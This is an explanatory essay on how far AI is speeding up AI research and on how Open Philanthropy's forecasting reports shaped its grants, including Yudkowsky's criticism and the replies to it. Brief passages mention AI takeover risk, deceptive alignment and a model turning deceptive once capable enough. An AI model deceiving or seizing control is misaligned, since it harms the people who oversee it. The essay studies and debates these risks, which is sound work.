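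### AI is speeding up AI research, but by how much?

The clearest change since 2020 is in how AI laboratories write code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots in 2023, and that AI agents were writing entire files a few years later. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article about Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude models now write 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it previewed its coding agent. Anthropic has also reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

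Research doesn't necessarily speed up as much as code output, because AI can make code longer without making it more useful. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks unusually demanding contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors merged such work rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This measures research less directly than a productivity estimate does, but it doesn't rely on people judging themselves.

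METR also tested AI working alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The news site The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, or about 4% per improvement. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours, costing about $2,500, for each 1% improvement. Six AI models started from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions.

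Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether this kind of help is enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. Their condition is

return to research × research gain from better AI × capability gain from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1. The last term is 6.5, from the same relationship that gives 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute. The middle term must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

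To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, so the feedback is a little over half as strong as the threshold requires. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers nearly twelve times as productive.

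That conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If we use Ho's estimate of a tenfold gain instead of a threefold one, and keep the same growth in research effort, the return to research doubles to 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, below the estimated gain of 9%. But research effort may have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Counting that compute as research effort would lower the return and raise the threshold again. If AI only doubles researchers' productivity, the gain is about 4% per point, which is below the threshold under either estimate of algorithmic progress.

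In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they think the effect has been getting stronger. Forecasters METR surveyed in August 2025 considered a major acceleration possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

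AI might also speed up research for a while and then run out of easy gains. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that can pick only some of the apples on a tree. Suppose two processes each use half the computation in training, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated all the computation that process uses, training would still need half as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce temporary growth spurts. They also think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow tasks with easily checked results, such as programming and mathematics, so AI research could speed up while most of the economy changes little.

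Slower growth in computation could also weaken the feedback, and local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But better AI can attract more investment and pay for more chips, and the calculation leaves out this economic feedback.

Even good measurements might give little warning that the feedback had become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for epidemics, to separate improvements that compound over successive generations of AI (above 1) from those that fade (below 1). It finds that the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast while the number is still below 1.

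For example, suppose that algorithmic efficiency currently triples each year, and that from now on its growth rate rises in proportion to efficiency to the power 0.1. After one year, efficiency would be growing about 3.4-fold a year, which is far too small a change to detect when estimates of the current rate range from twofold to fiftyfold. The rate would reach about elevenfold after five years and, in the equation, become infinite after nine. This path has no jumps, but for the first year or two it would look almost the same as steady exponential progress.

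## How far the reports shaped grants and research priorities

Open Philanthropy was already funding AI safety work four years before Cotra finished her draft. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. AI risk would probably have been one of the funder's causes without this belief, but in a passage quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he called the belief important for giving the cause as high a priority as he planned. Large grants followed, including $500,000 to MIRI in 2016 and $30 million over three years to OpenAI in 2017.

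The staff reports later gave probabilities close to Karnofsky's initial estimate. For 2036, the end of his twenty-year period, Cotra's best guess was 18%, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, and Davidson's semi-informative priors gave 8%. If a chance of about 10% was enough to justify the spending, neither report was a strong reason to expand or shrink the programme. The reports could still have affected which projects got money and what researchers chose to work on.

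### Yudkowsky's accusation

In December 2025, Yudkowsky posted his account of Open Philanthropy's history on two forums and invited people with inside knowledge to refute it. He believed that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the funder and allied effective altruists in Oxford had wrongly put the median date for AGI thirty or more years away and the chance of AI ruining humanity's future at 10% or less. He alleged that these beliefs controlled funding and that the funder promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

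As examples, he cited Cotra's draft for the date and, for the risk, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in which Carlsmith arrived at about 5%. For the link to funding, he relied mainly on his memory of Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra and Carlsmith were representative of the funder's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises.

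Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if shown a case from before ChatGPT in which someone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the risk had directed a substantial amount of money, or in which the funder had put its reputation behind such views. Internal debate and forum posts by staff wouldn't count. Neither would public concessions like "10% by 2036", which he thought did harm. He compared them to a passenger in an expensive suit announcing a 10% chance that the ship will sink within a week, while someone else is trying to get people into the lifeboats.

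### Acting on the less likely case

A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, conceded that if one had to assign beliefs to the organisation as it was in 2020, a median timeline of about thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin would be reasonable. But the researcher thought these beliefs had made little difference to grants for technical research, because people nearly always prefer to work on scenarios where AI arrives soon or is very dangerous, which they have the best chance of influencing.

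Suppose a funder gives AI a 20% chance of arriving within fifteen years and an 80% chance of arriving later, and thinks that a dollar spent now does five times as much good in the early case. The early case then contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of expected benefit and the late case contributes 0.8. So 56% of the expected benefit comes from a scenario the funder considers unlikely. The funder's median date for AI's arrival is therefore little help in choosing which projects to support.

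Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, another organisation Open Philanthropy has funded, argued that the staff had behaved this way. He thought most of the money for AI safety had gone to projects aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. Many of the staff also held such views. He pointed to the 2016 statement as written proof that the possibility of AI within twenty years had affected strategy. He believed the risk estimates had affected grants in the same way, but he gave no similar evidence for this.

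Karnofsky, who oversaw the funder's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, also answered. He said that he spent significant time in those years asking what the funder should do if AI were ten, five or even three years away. He had thought a 10% to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was more than enough to justify urgent action. He compared himself to a trader, who has to decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge the risk but doesn't need a full forecast of its price. He now puts the chance by about 2031 above 50%, and he accepted that his old dates might count as bad.

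He was less willing to accept that shorter timelines would have led to better grants. The people who expected shorter timelines had mostly wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and some had treated the amount spent as a target to maximise. He was glad he hadn't followed that advice.

These replies weaken the charge that a thirty-year median controlled the funding, though they are mostly recollections by people who ran the programme or received its money. Karnofsky described how he planned but named no grant that resulted. Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the leverage argument. He thought that a funder that says AI is probably far off and probably survivable, but pays for papers just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good.

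### Did grantees tell the funder what it wanted to hear?

Yudkowsky suspected that funding influenced research even when nobody intended it to. Researchers know who pays them, and funders tend to select people whose views they find reasonable. He declined to estimate how much each of these factors contributed.

The former CHAI researcher remembered staff working hard to prevent this. In one conversation, someone from Open Philanthropy refused to give their view on a question because they didn't want grantees to fit their work to the funder's opinions. The researcher found this frustrating and argued that the group was far too opinionated to adopt anyone's beliefs without examining them. But grantees could still read what the funder had already published, and one who couldn't get an answer in person might well have treated Cotra's draft as the best available guide to what the staff thought.

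Some people kept quiet for a different reason. Another participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who were close to Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in without also convincing them that it was dangerous.

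If that memory is accurate, people around the funder expected AI sooner than the public record suggests. The philosopher William MacAskill had the same impression. In the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that in 2017 close advisers to Open Philanthropy had expected AI within ten to twenty years, and that people around the funder generally had shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report.

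In the same year, Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six were less than twenty years away, which is good evidence against Yudkowsky's description of Oxford. It is only indirect evidence about Open Philanthropy, because those eight people didn't run it.

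So, at least on dates, the evidence supports his charge of promotion better than his charge of control. People with short timelines had influence over the funder, but some of them kept quiet, and the detailed public forecast had a median of 2050. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also worked in Oxford, found it slightly confounding that the reports' authors worked for a large funder, but he saw the reports as earnest attempts to work out what was true and to let others criticise the reasoning.

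It is also unclear what better forecast the funder could have promoted. Karnofsky knew of very few people who had made comparably specific predictions that now look more accurate, though he credited Kokotajlo with one. Yudkowsky's own public statements about dates were mainly a half-serious bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030 and a tweet in December 2022. He replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying many wrong things.

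### What the MIRI grants show

Yudkowsky's memory concerned MIRI, so the grants it received are the best place to look for the effect he describes. According to one commenter, who cited Open Philanthropy's write-up of the first grant, in 2016, the funder considered amounts from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lowest because of the signal it would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks when Open Philanthropy's staff consulted them, and that the staff worried about their own credibility.

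In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a larger grant to MIRI, of $3.75 million over three years. It explained that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's papers very favourably, and that it had by then made more grants in the field, so a big one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. In April 2020 it recommended $7.7 million over two years, MIRI's largest grant up to that time. Its yearly support rose from $0.5 million to $1.25 million and then to almost $4 million.

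The reasons Open Philanthropy gave in 2016 and 2017 concerned the quality of MIRI's research and Open Philanthropy's own reputation, not a disagreement over forecasts. The 2020 grant is harder for Yudkowsky to explain, because Cotra's draft was already circulating internally that spring and MIRI was well known for its pessimism. The grant doesn't completely refute him, since MIRI might have received even more from a funder that agreed with it, and written reasons can leave out what staff say in meetings. But nothing in the record suggests that the biological anchors report reduced MIRI's funding.

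Open Philanthropy's concern about reputation cost MIRI money in 2016, which supports a weaker version of Yudkowsky's complaint. Open Philanthropy cared what respectable outsiders thought, and most of them considered AI risk a strange thing to worry about.

### The 2021 call for proposals

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals for AI alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems, the kind of AI then making progress. It offered up to $1 million each and described four areas of interest: measuring and forecasting risks, improving the human feedback that trains AI, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a neural network) and making AI truthful.

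Cotra wrote the description of the second area, and two of Karnofsky's original advisers, Steinhardt and Olah, wrote the descriptions of the first and third. This is the most direct connection between the staff reports and the distribution of money, because Cotra had forecast that scaled-up deep learning could produce transformative AI and was now helping to specify research on deep learning. The connection is through Cotra herself, however, and a similar call might well have gone out without her report, since Steinhardt and Olah already worked on deep learning systems and had advised the funder since 2016.

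The call also fits the replies to Yudkowsky better than his accusation. If the funder had planned only for AI thirty years away, it would have had less reason to pay for experiments on the models of 2021, which would be obsolete long before then. It could still have paid for them if it expected researchers to learn general lessons from old models.

### Paying to measure the trends

Epoch AI is a clearer case, because the influence is documented. Open Philanthropy gave it about $2 million in general support in 2022, the year it was founded. Epoch collected data on training computation, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency, the three quantities Cotra had projected for Open Philanthropy with little evidence. It also programmed Davidson's takeoff model, Open Philanthropy's next forecast.

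That relationship affects how much independent support later work can provide. When Epoch AI uses a compute-based model, it is partly continuing a line of research that its funder started. Its measurements are more independent evidence. Several of them showed that Cotra had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which suggests that the funder was not trying to protect her 2050 median.

The public record of grants reflects staff opinion better for those years than for later ones. A commenter in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum page kept by Muehlhauser, warned that it no longer made sense to say simply that Open Philanthropy funds a project. Its staff recommend grants to Good Ventures, and what Good Ventures is likely to fund may differ from what the staff would choose.

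### A prize for changing the funder's mind

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might alter its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and six winners, who shared $225,000:

| Prize | Winning essay | Direction |
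|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Markets are not expecting AI in the next 30 years | Later |
| $50,000 | Evolution provides no evidence for the "sharp left turn" | Safer |
| $37,500 | Deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely by default | Safer |
| $37,500 | Reference classes for AI catastrophe and takeover | No direction in the title |
| $25,000 | Imitation learning is probably existentially safe | Safer |
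| $25,000 | Parameter uncertainty in forecasts of AI risk | Safer |

The funder awarded another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters (skilled general forecasters) debated catastrophic risks with specialists. The superforecasters were much less worried about AI than the funder's staff were, and Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI.

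Yudkowsky cited the contest as proof that the funder rewarded only criticism that fit its existing leanings. His description of the winners is close to correct. But a prize for challenging a worldview ought to go to people who disagree with it, and if the judges thought calmer forecasts were the best challenge, they presumably saw themselves as more worried than the winners. The judges also said that they didn't endorse every conclusion, and that some entries won for clearly stating an argument the judges rejected. The lack of winners who argued for more worry is still awkward, since the staff's forecasts had already moved towards earlier dates. The contest also took place after ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence about the years he asked about.

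He also suggested that the superforecasters had worked out which answers would please the funder. The dates don't fit this well, since the tournament ended in October 2022 and Open Philanthropy hadn't specifically funded it, although it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research that December. As a commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out, the superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Cotra had publicly forecast a $1 billion run by 2025, so forecasters who wanted to flatter her employer would have given much higher numbers.

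Yudkowsky conceded that this should move him somewhat towards believing that the superforecasters were honest but wrong. Steinhardt added that Open Philanthropy had paid for a separate set of AI forecasts he had organised, and that these had also underestimated progress.

### Evidence about takeoff speed

The two sides argued about when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Someone can hold any opinion on those questions and expect either a gradual or a sudden takeoff. So even if Yudkowsky were right about everything, he would not have shown that the funder based its grants on gradualism.

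The essay contest is a small piece of evidence, because one of its two first prizes went to Quintin Pope's argument about sudden jumps, even though the stated subjects were dates and risk. A "sharp left turn" happens when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. People who expect one often cite human evolution. Pope argued that humans pulled ahead because culture began to pass on what individuals learned, when previously nearly all of that knowledge had been lost with each generation. He said AI developers don't discard what their systems learn in this way, so they can't make a similar gain by starting to keep it. The judges evidently thought this a valuable argument against one reason to expect a jump, though they said the prize didn't mean they accepted it.

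Davidson's 2023 report is stronger evidence that Open Philanthropy took the question seriously. Someone who helped with the engineering recalled that the basic model existed as a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking how robust the results were, and the report was nearly final before ChatGPT came out. This timing counters the suspicion that Open Philanthropy had held back a report with short timelines until such timelines became respectable.

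The publication date also limits how much the report could have influenced the 2021 call for proposals, which came out more than a year before most people could read the results. Staff may have seen an early version of the model by then, but a belief in gradual takeoff could also have come from Christiano's essays or from conversations with him. Davidson did change some minds later. Cotra moved her median partly because of his work, and the former CHAI researcher thought the takeoff report had changed opinions more than further work on biological anchors would have.

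Grants are a poor guide to a funder's beliefs about takeoff, for the same reason they are a poor guide to its beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive. A funder might consider gradual and sudden takeoff equally likely, but think that experiments on today's models are three times as useful if takeoff is gradual. Three-quarters of the expected benefit would then come from the gradual case, so this funder could support the same experiments as one convinced that takeoff will be gradual.

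### Practising on weaker models

In March 2021, six months after posting her draft, Cotra proposed that researchers practise alignment on existing large models. GPT-3, for example, was trained on a great deal of medical text and might in some sense contain more information about an illness than a typical patient has. But because it was trained to predict text, it would often repeat common mistakes instead of giving the best advice it could. She suggested choosing tasks such as giving medical advice, where a model might be able to do better than the people training it, and finding ways to make it do so.

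She also described how to check the results. People without expert knowledge try to get good answers from the model, using any method except asking an expert. Experts then judge how well they did. She called the method "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. The non-experts stand in for humanity in a future where AI knows more than anyone, and the experts provide a check that won't be available then.

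This proposal relies on a version of smooth response. The lessons carry over if dangerous systems resemble current ones and the differences appear gradually, so that researchers can see a technique fail on a weaker model and fix it before the next. Researchers may learn little from the practice if the first dangerous AI comes from a new method, or becomes deceptive only once it is capable enough to succeed. Yudkowsky's objection to gradualism therefore also applies to this kind of research.

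Cotra's sandwiching proposal had a documented influence on later research. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic used sandwiching by name in an experiment on difficult multiple-choice questions. People who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model or the people on their own. But nobody has documented that Cotra's compute forecast led to the proposal. Christiano had been arguing for years that researchers should prepare for powerful AI built with familiar methods, and he, Amodei and others had trained AI systems on human preferences in 2017. The forecast and the proposal could easily both have come from the same outlook.

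### Planning for AI built soon

In 2022, Karnofsky tried a different kind of preparation, which he called *nearcasting*. It means answering strategic questions as if the crucial events will happen in a world much like today's, with methods close to current ones. In an essay included in Open Philanthropy's collection of staff writings, he imagined an AI company that believes it can develop transformative AI within a year, and he asked what the company could do to make the system safe.

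He built on an analysis from the same year, in which Cotra argued that if companies race to train the most powerful systems they can in the most straightforward way, an AI takeover is more likely than not unless they take specific precautions. Her work clearly influenced her colleague's, though through her analysis of risk rather than her forecast of dates.

Both essays are also relevant to Yudkowsky's accusation because they appeared before ChatGPT. In one, a senior figure at the funder planned for AI arriving within a year. In the other, an author whose 2020 draft Yudkowsky presented as the official view gave a conditional risk far above 10%. In August 2022, Karnofsky also wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. By Yudkowsky's standard, none of this counts unless it affected funding, and Karnofsky published his essays on his own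 blog, outside his work for the funder.

Nearcasting borrows the idea that something like current deep learning will be enough for transformative AI, but it does not fully fit a gradual takeoff because it assumes a world much like today's. Under the early impact assumption, weaker systems would already have transformed much of the economy by the time a company was a year away from transformative AI. Karnofsky accepted that unrealism in order to have something definite to plan for. His scenario is more useful to someone who expects transformative AI to arrive before the economy has changed much.

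### From measuring compute to governing it

Cotra's report made training computation the central quantity in many discussions of AI's future, and a field of policy research has since developed around it. This field studies *compute governance*, the use of control over computer chips to influence how people develop AI. A government might require developers to report very large training runs or restrict who can buy the most advanced chips.

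Some of the connection between the reports and later research can be traced. Lennart Heim, a leading researcher in the field, discussed Cotra's projections of budgets and hardware in a 2021 series of essays on transformative AI and compute. He later worked with Epoch AI on its data about training runs, and in 2024 he and Girish Sastry were among the lead authors on a long paper about governing computing power.

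But the paper's main arguments don't depend on comparing computers with brains. They are that large collections of chips are easy to detect, their owners can deny other people access to them, regulators can count them, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Interest in the growth of training compute also predates Cotra's report. In 2018, Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published a widely read chart showing that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. The report probably helped spread a concern with compute that Cotra had partly learned from others.

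Policies that set a threshold in FLOP depend more than the rest of the field on capability rising smoothly with training computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This is sensible if models trained with more computation are usually more capable. It works less well when developers copy a strong model's abilities into a small one, or use more computation when running a model. A sudden gain from a new algorithm would be a bigger problem, because developers could then train a dangerous model below the threshold without having to report it.

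### The "Most Important Century" essays

Few people were likely to read several very long technical reports, so Karnofsky rewrote their conclusions for a general audience. His "Most Important Century" series, published on Cold Takes in 2021, argues that advanced AI could speed up science and technology so much that this century matters more than any other. It draws on the staff's work on growth, the brain and when transformative AI might arrive.

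Karnofsky's motive was partly that nobody had yet written the argument down clearly in one place. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he also said that the funder's bottleneck was how few people saw the world as it did. That amounts to an intention to persuade. The former CHAI researcher didn't recall Open Philanthropy doing anything mainly to promote its forecasts, and that may be true of the reports. But Cotra had asked readers not to pass her key graphics around, and less than a year later the head of the organisation was publicly recommending her forecast as the most informative he knew of.

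Karnofsky reported the numbers faithfully. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compared his summary with the originals and found that they agreed when rounded to one significant digit. It also drew attention to how far Cotra's best guesses lay from the other estimates in her own report:

| Cotra's forecast for transformative AI | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
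| Probability by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Karnofsky acknowledged this uncertainty, but a single year is easier to remember than a fifty-year range. By 2025, Yudkowsky and many of the people answering him were mostly discussing the report as a forecast of "2050" or "thirty years".

The essays therefore probably brought the reports' ideas to people who never read the reports, though nobody has measured how many readers changed their careers or research as a result. They spread the forecast dates and the idea of explosive growth more than any view of takeoff. The series came out before Davidson published his takeoff model, and the forecasts it relied on don't describe the path to transformative AI.

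### Deference, and a framework that outlived its date

The former CHAI researcher agreed with Yudkowsky that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy. The researcher thought this was more because its staff had a reputation for thinking well than because they had money to give. Yudkowsky's own followers deferred to him in the same way, and both groups underestimated how much they did it. If this is right, much of the reports' effect could have been on people who never applied for a grant.

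The best-documented case of influence is Kokotajlo, and the influence ran in the opposite direction from the one Yudkowsky feared. Kokotajlo called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. When people asked for his own views, he first asked whether they had read it, because he thought every discussion should start from her framework. He replaced each input in her spreadsheet with the value he found most plausible and got a median of about 2030. He later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years.

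Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that could produce 2030 just as easily as 2050. He suspected that people started with an intuition and then looked for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Another commenter doubted that Kokotajlo's later forecasts built on Cotra's and thought he gave her too much credit. Kokotajlo's account of his reasoning is good evidence that Cotra influenced him, but it is not good evidence of how much she did.

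He adopted the structure of her forecast, in which growing inputs approach a threshold, but rejected her date. That structure may be the reports' most lasting effect on the field, since people who disagree by decades about when AI will arrive now often express the disagreement as different numbers in the same kind of model. They then share the assumption that inputs grow smoothly, which gets less scrutiny than the numbers.

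### What the funder says now

Open Philanthropy's collection of staff writings is still online under the organization's new name, Coefficient Giving. An editor's note warns that some of it may be out of date. The text, from October 2024, says that rapid advances have led many experts to expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, and it advises readers to give more weight to recent work than to anything from before 2023. The older work includes Cotra's draft, Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power and both of Davidson's 2021 reports.

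The collection itself is undated. The funder says its staff and grantees often disagree about AI. The collection's entry for Davidson's takeoff report gives the question he asked but leaves out his answer of about three years.
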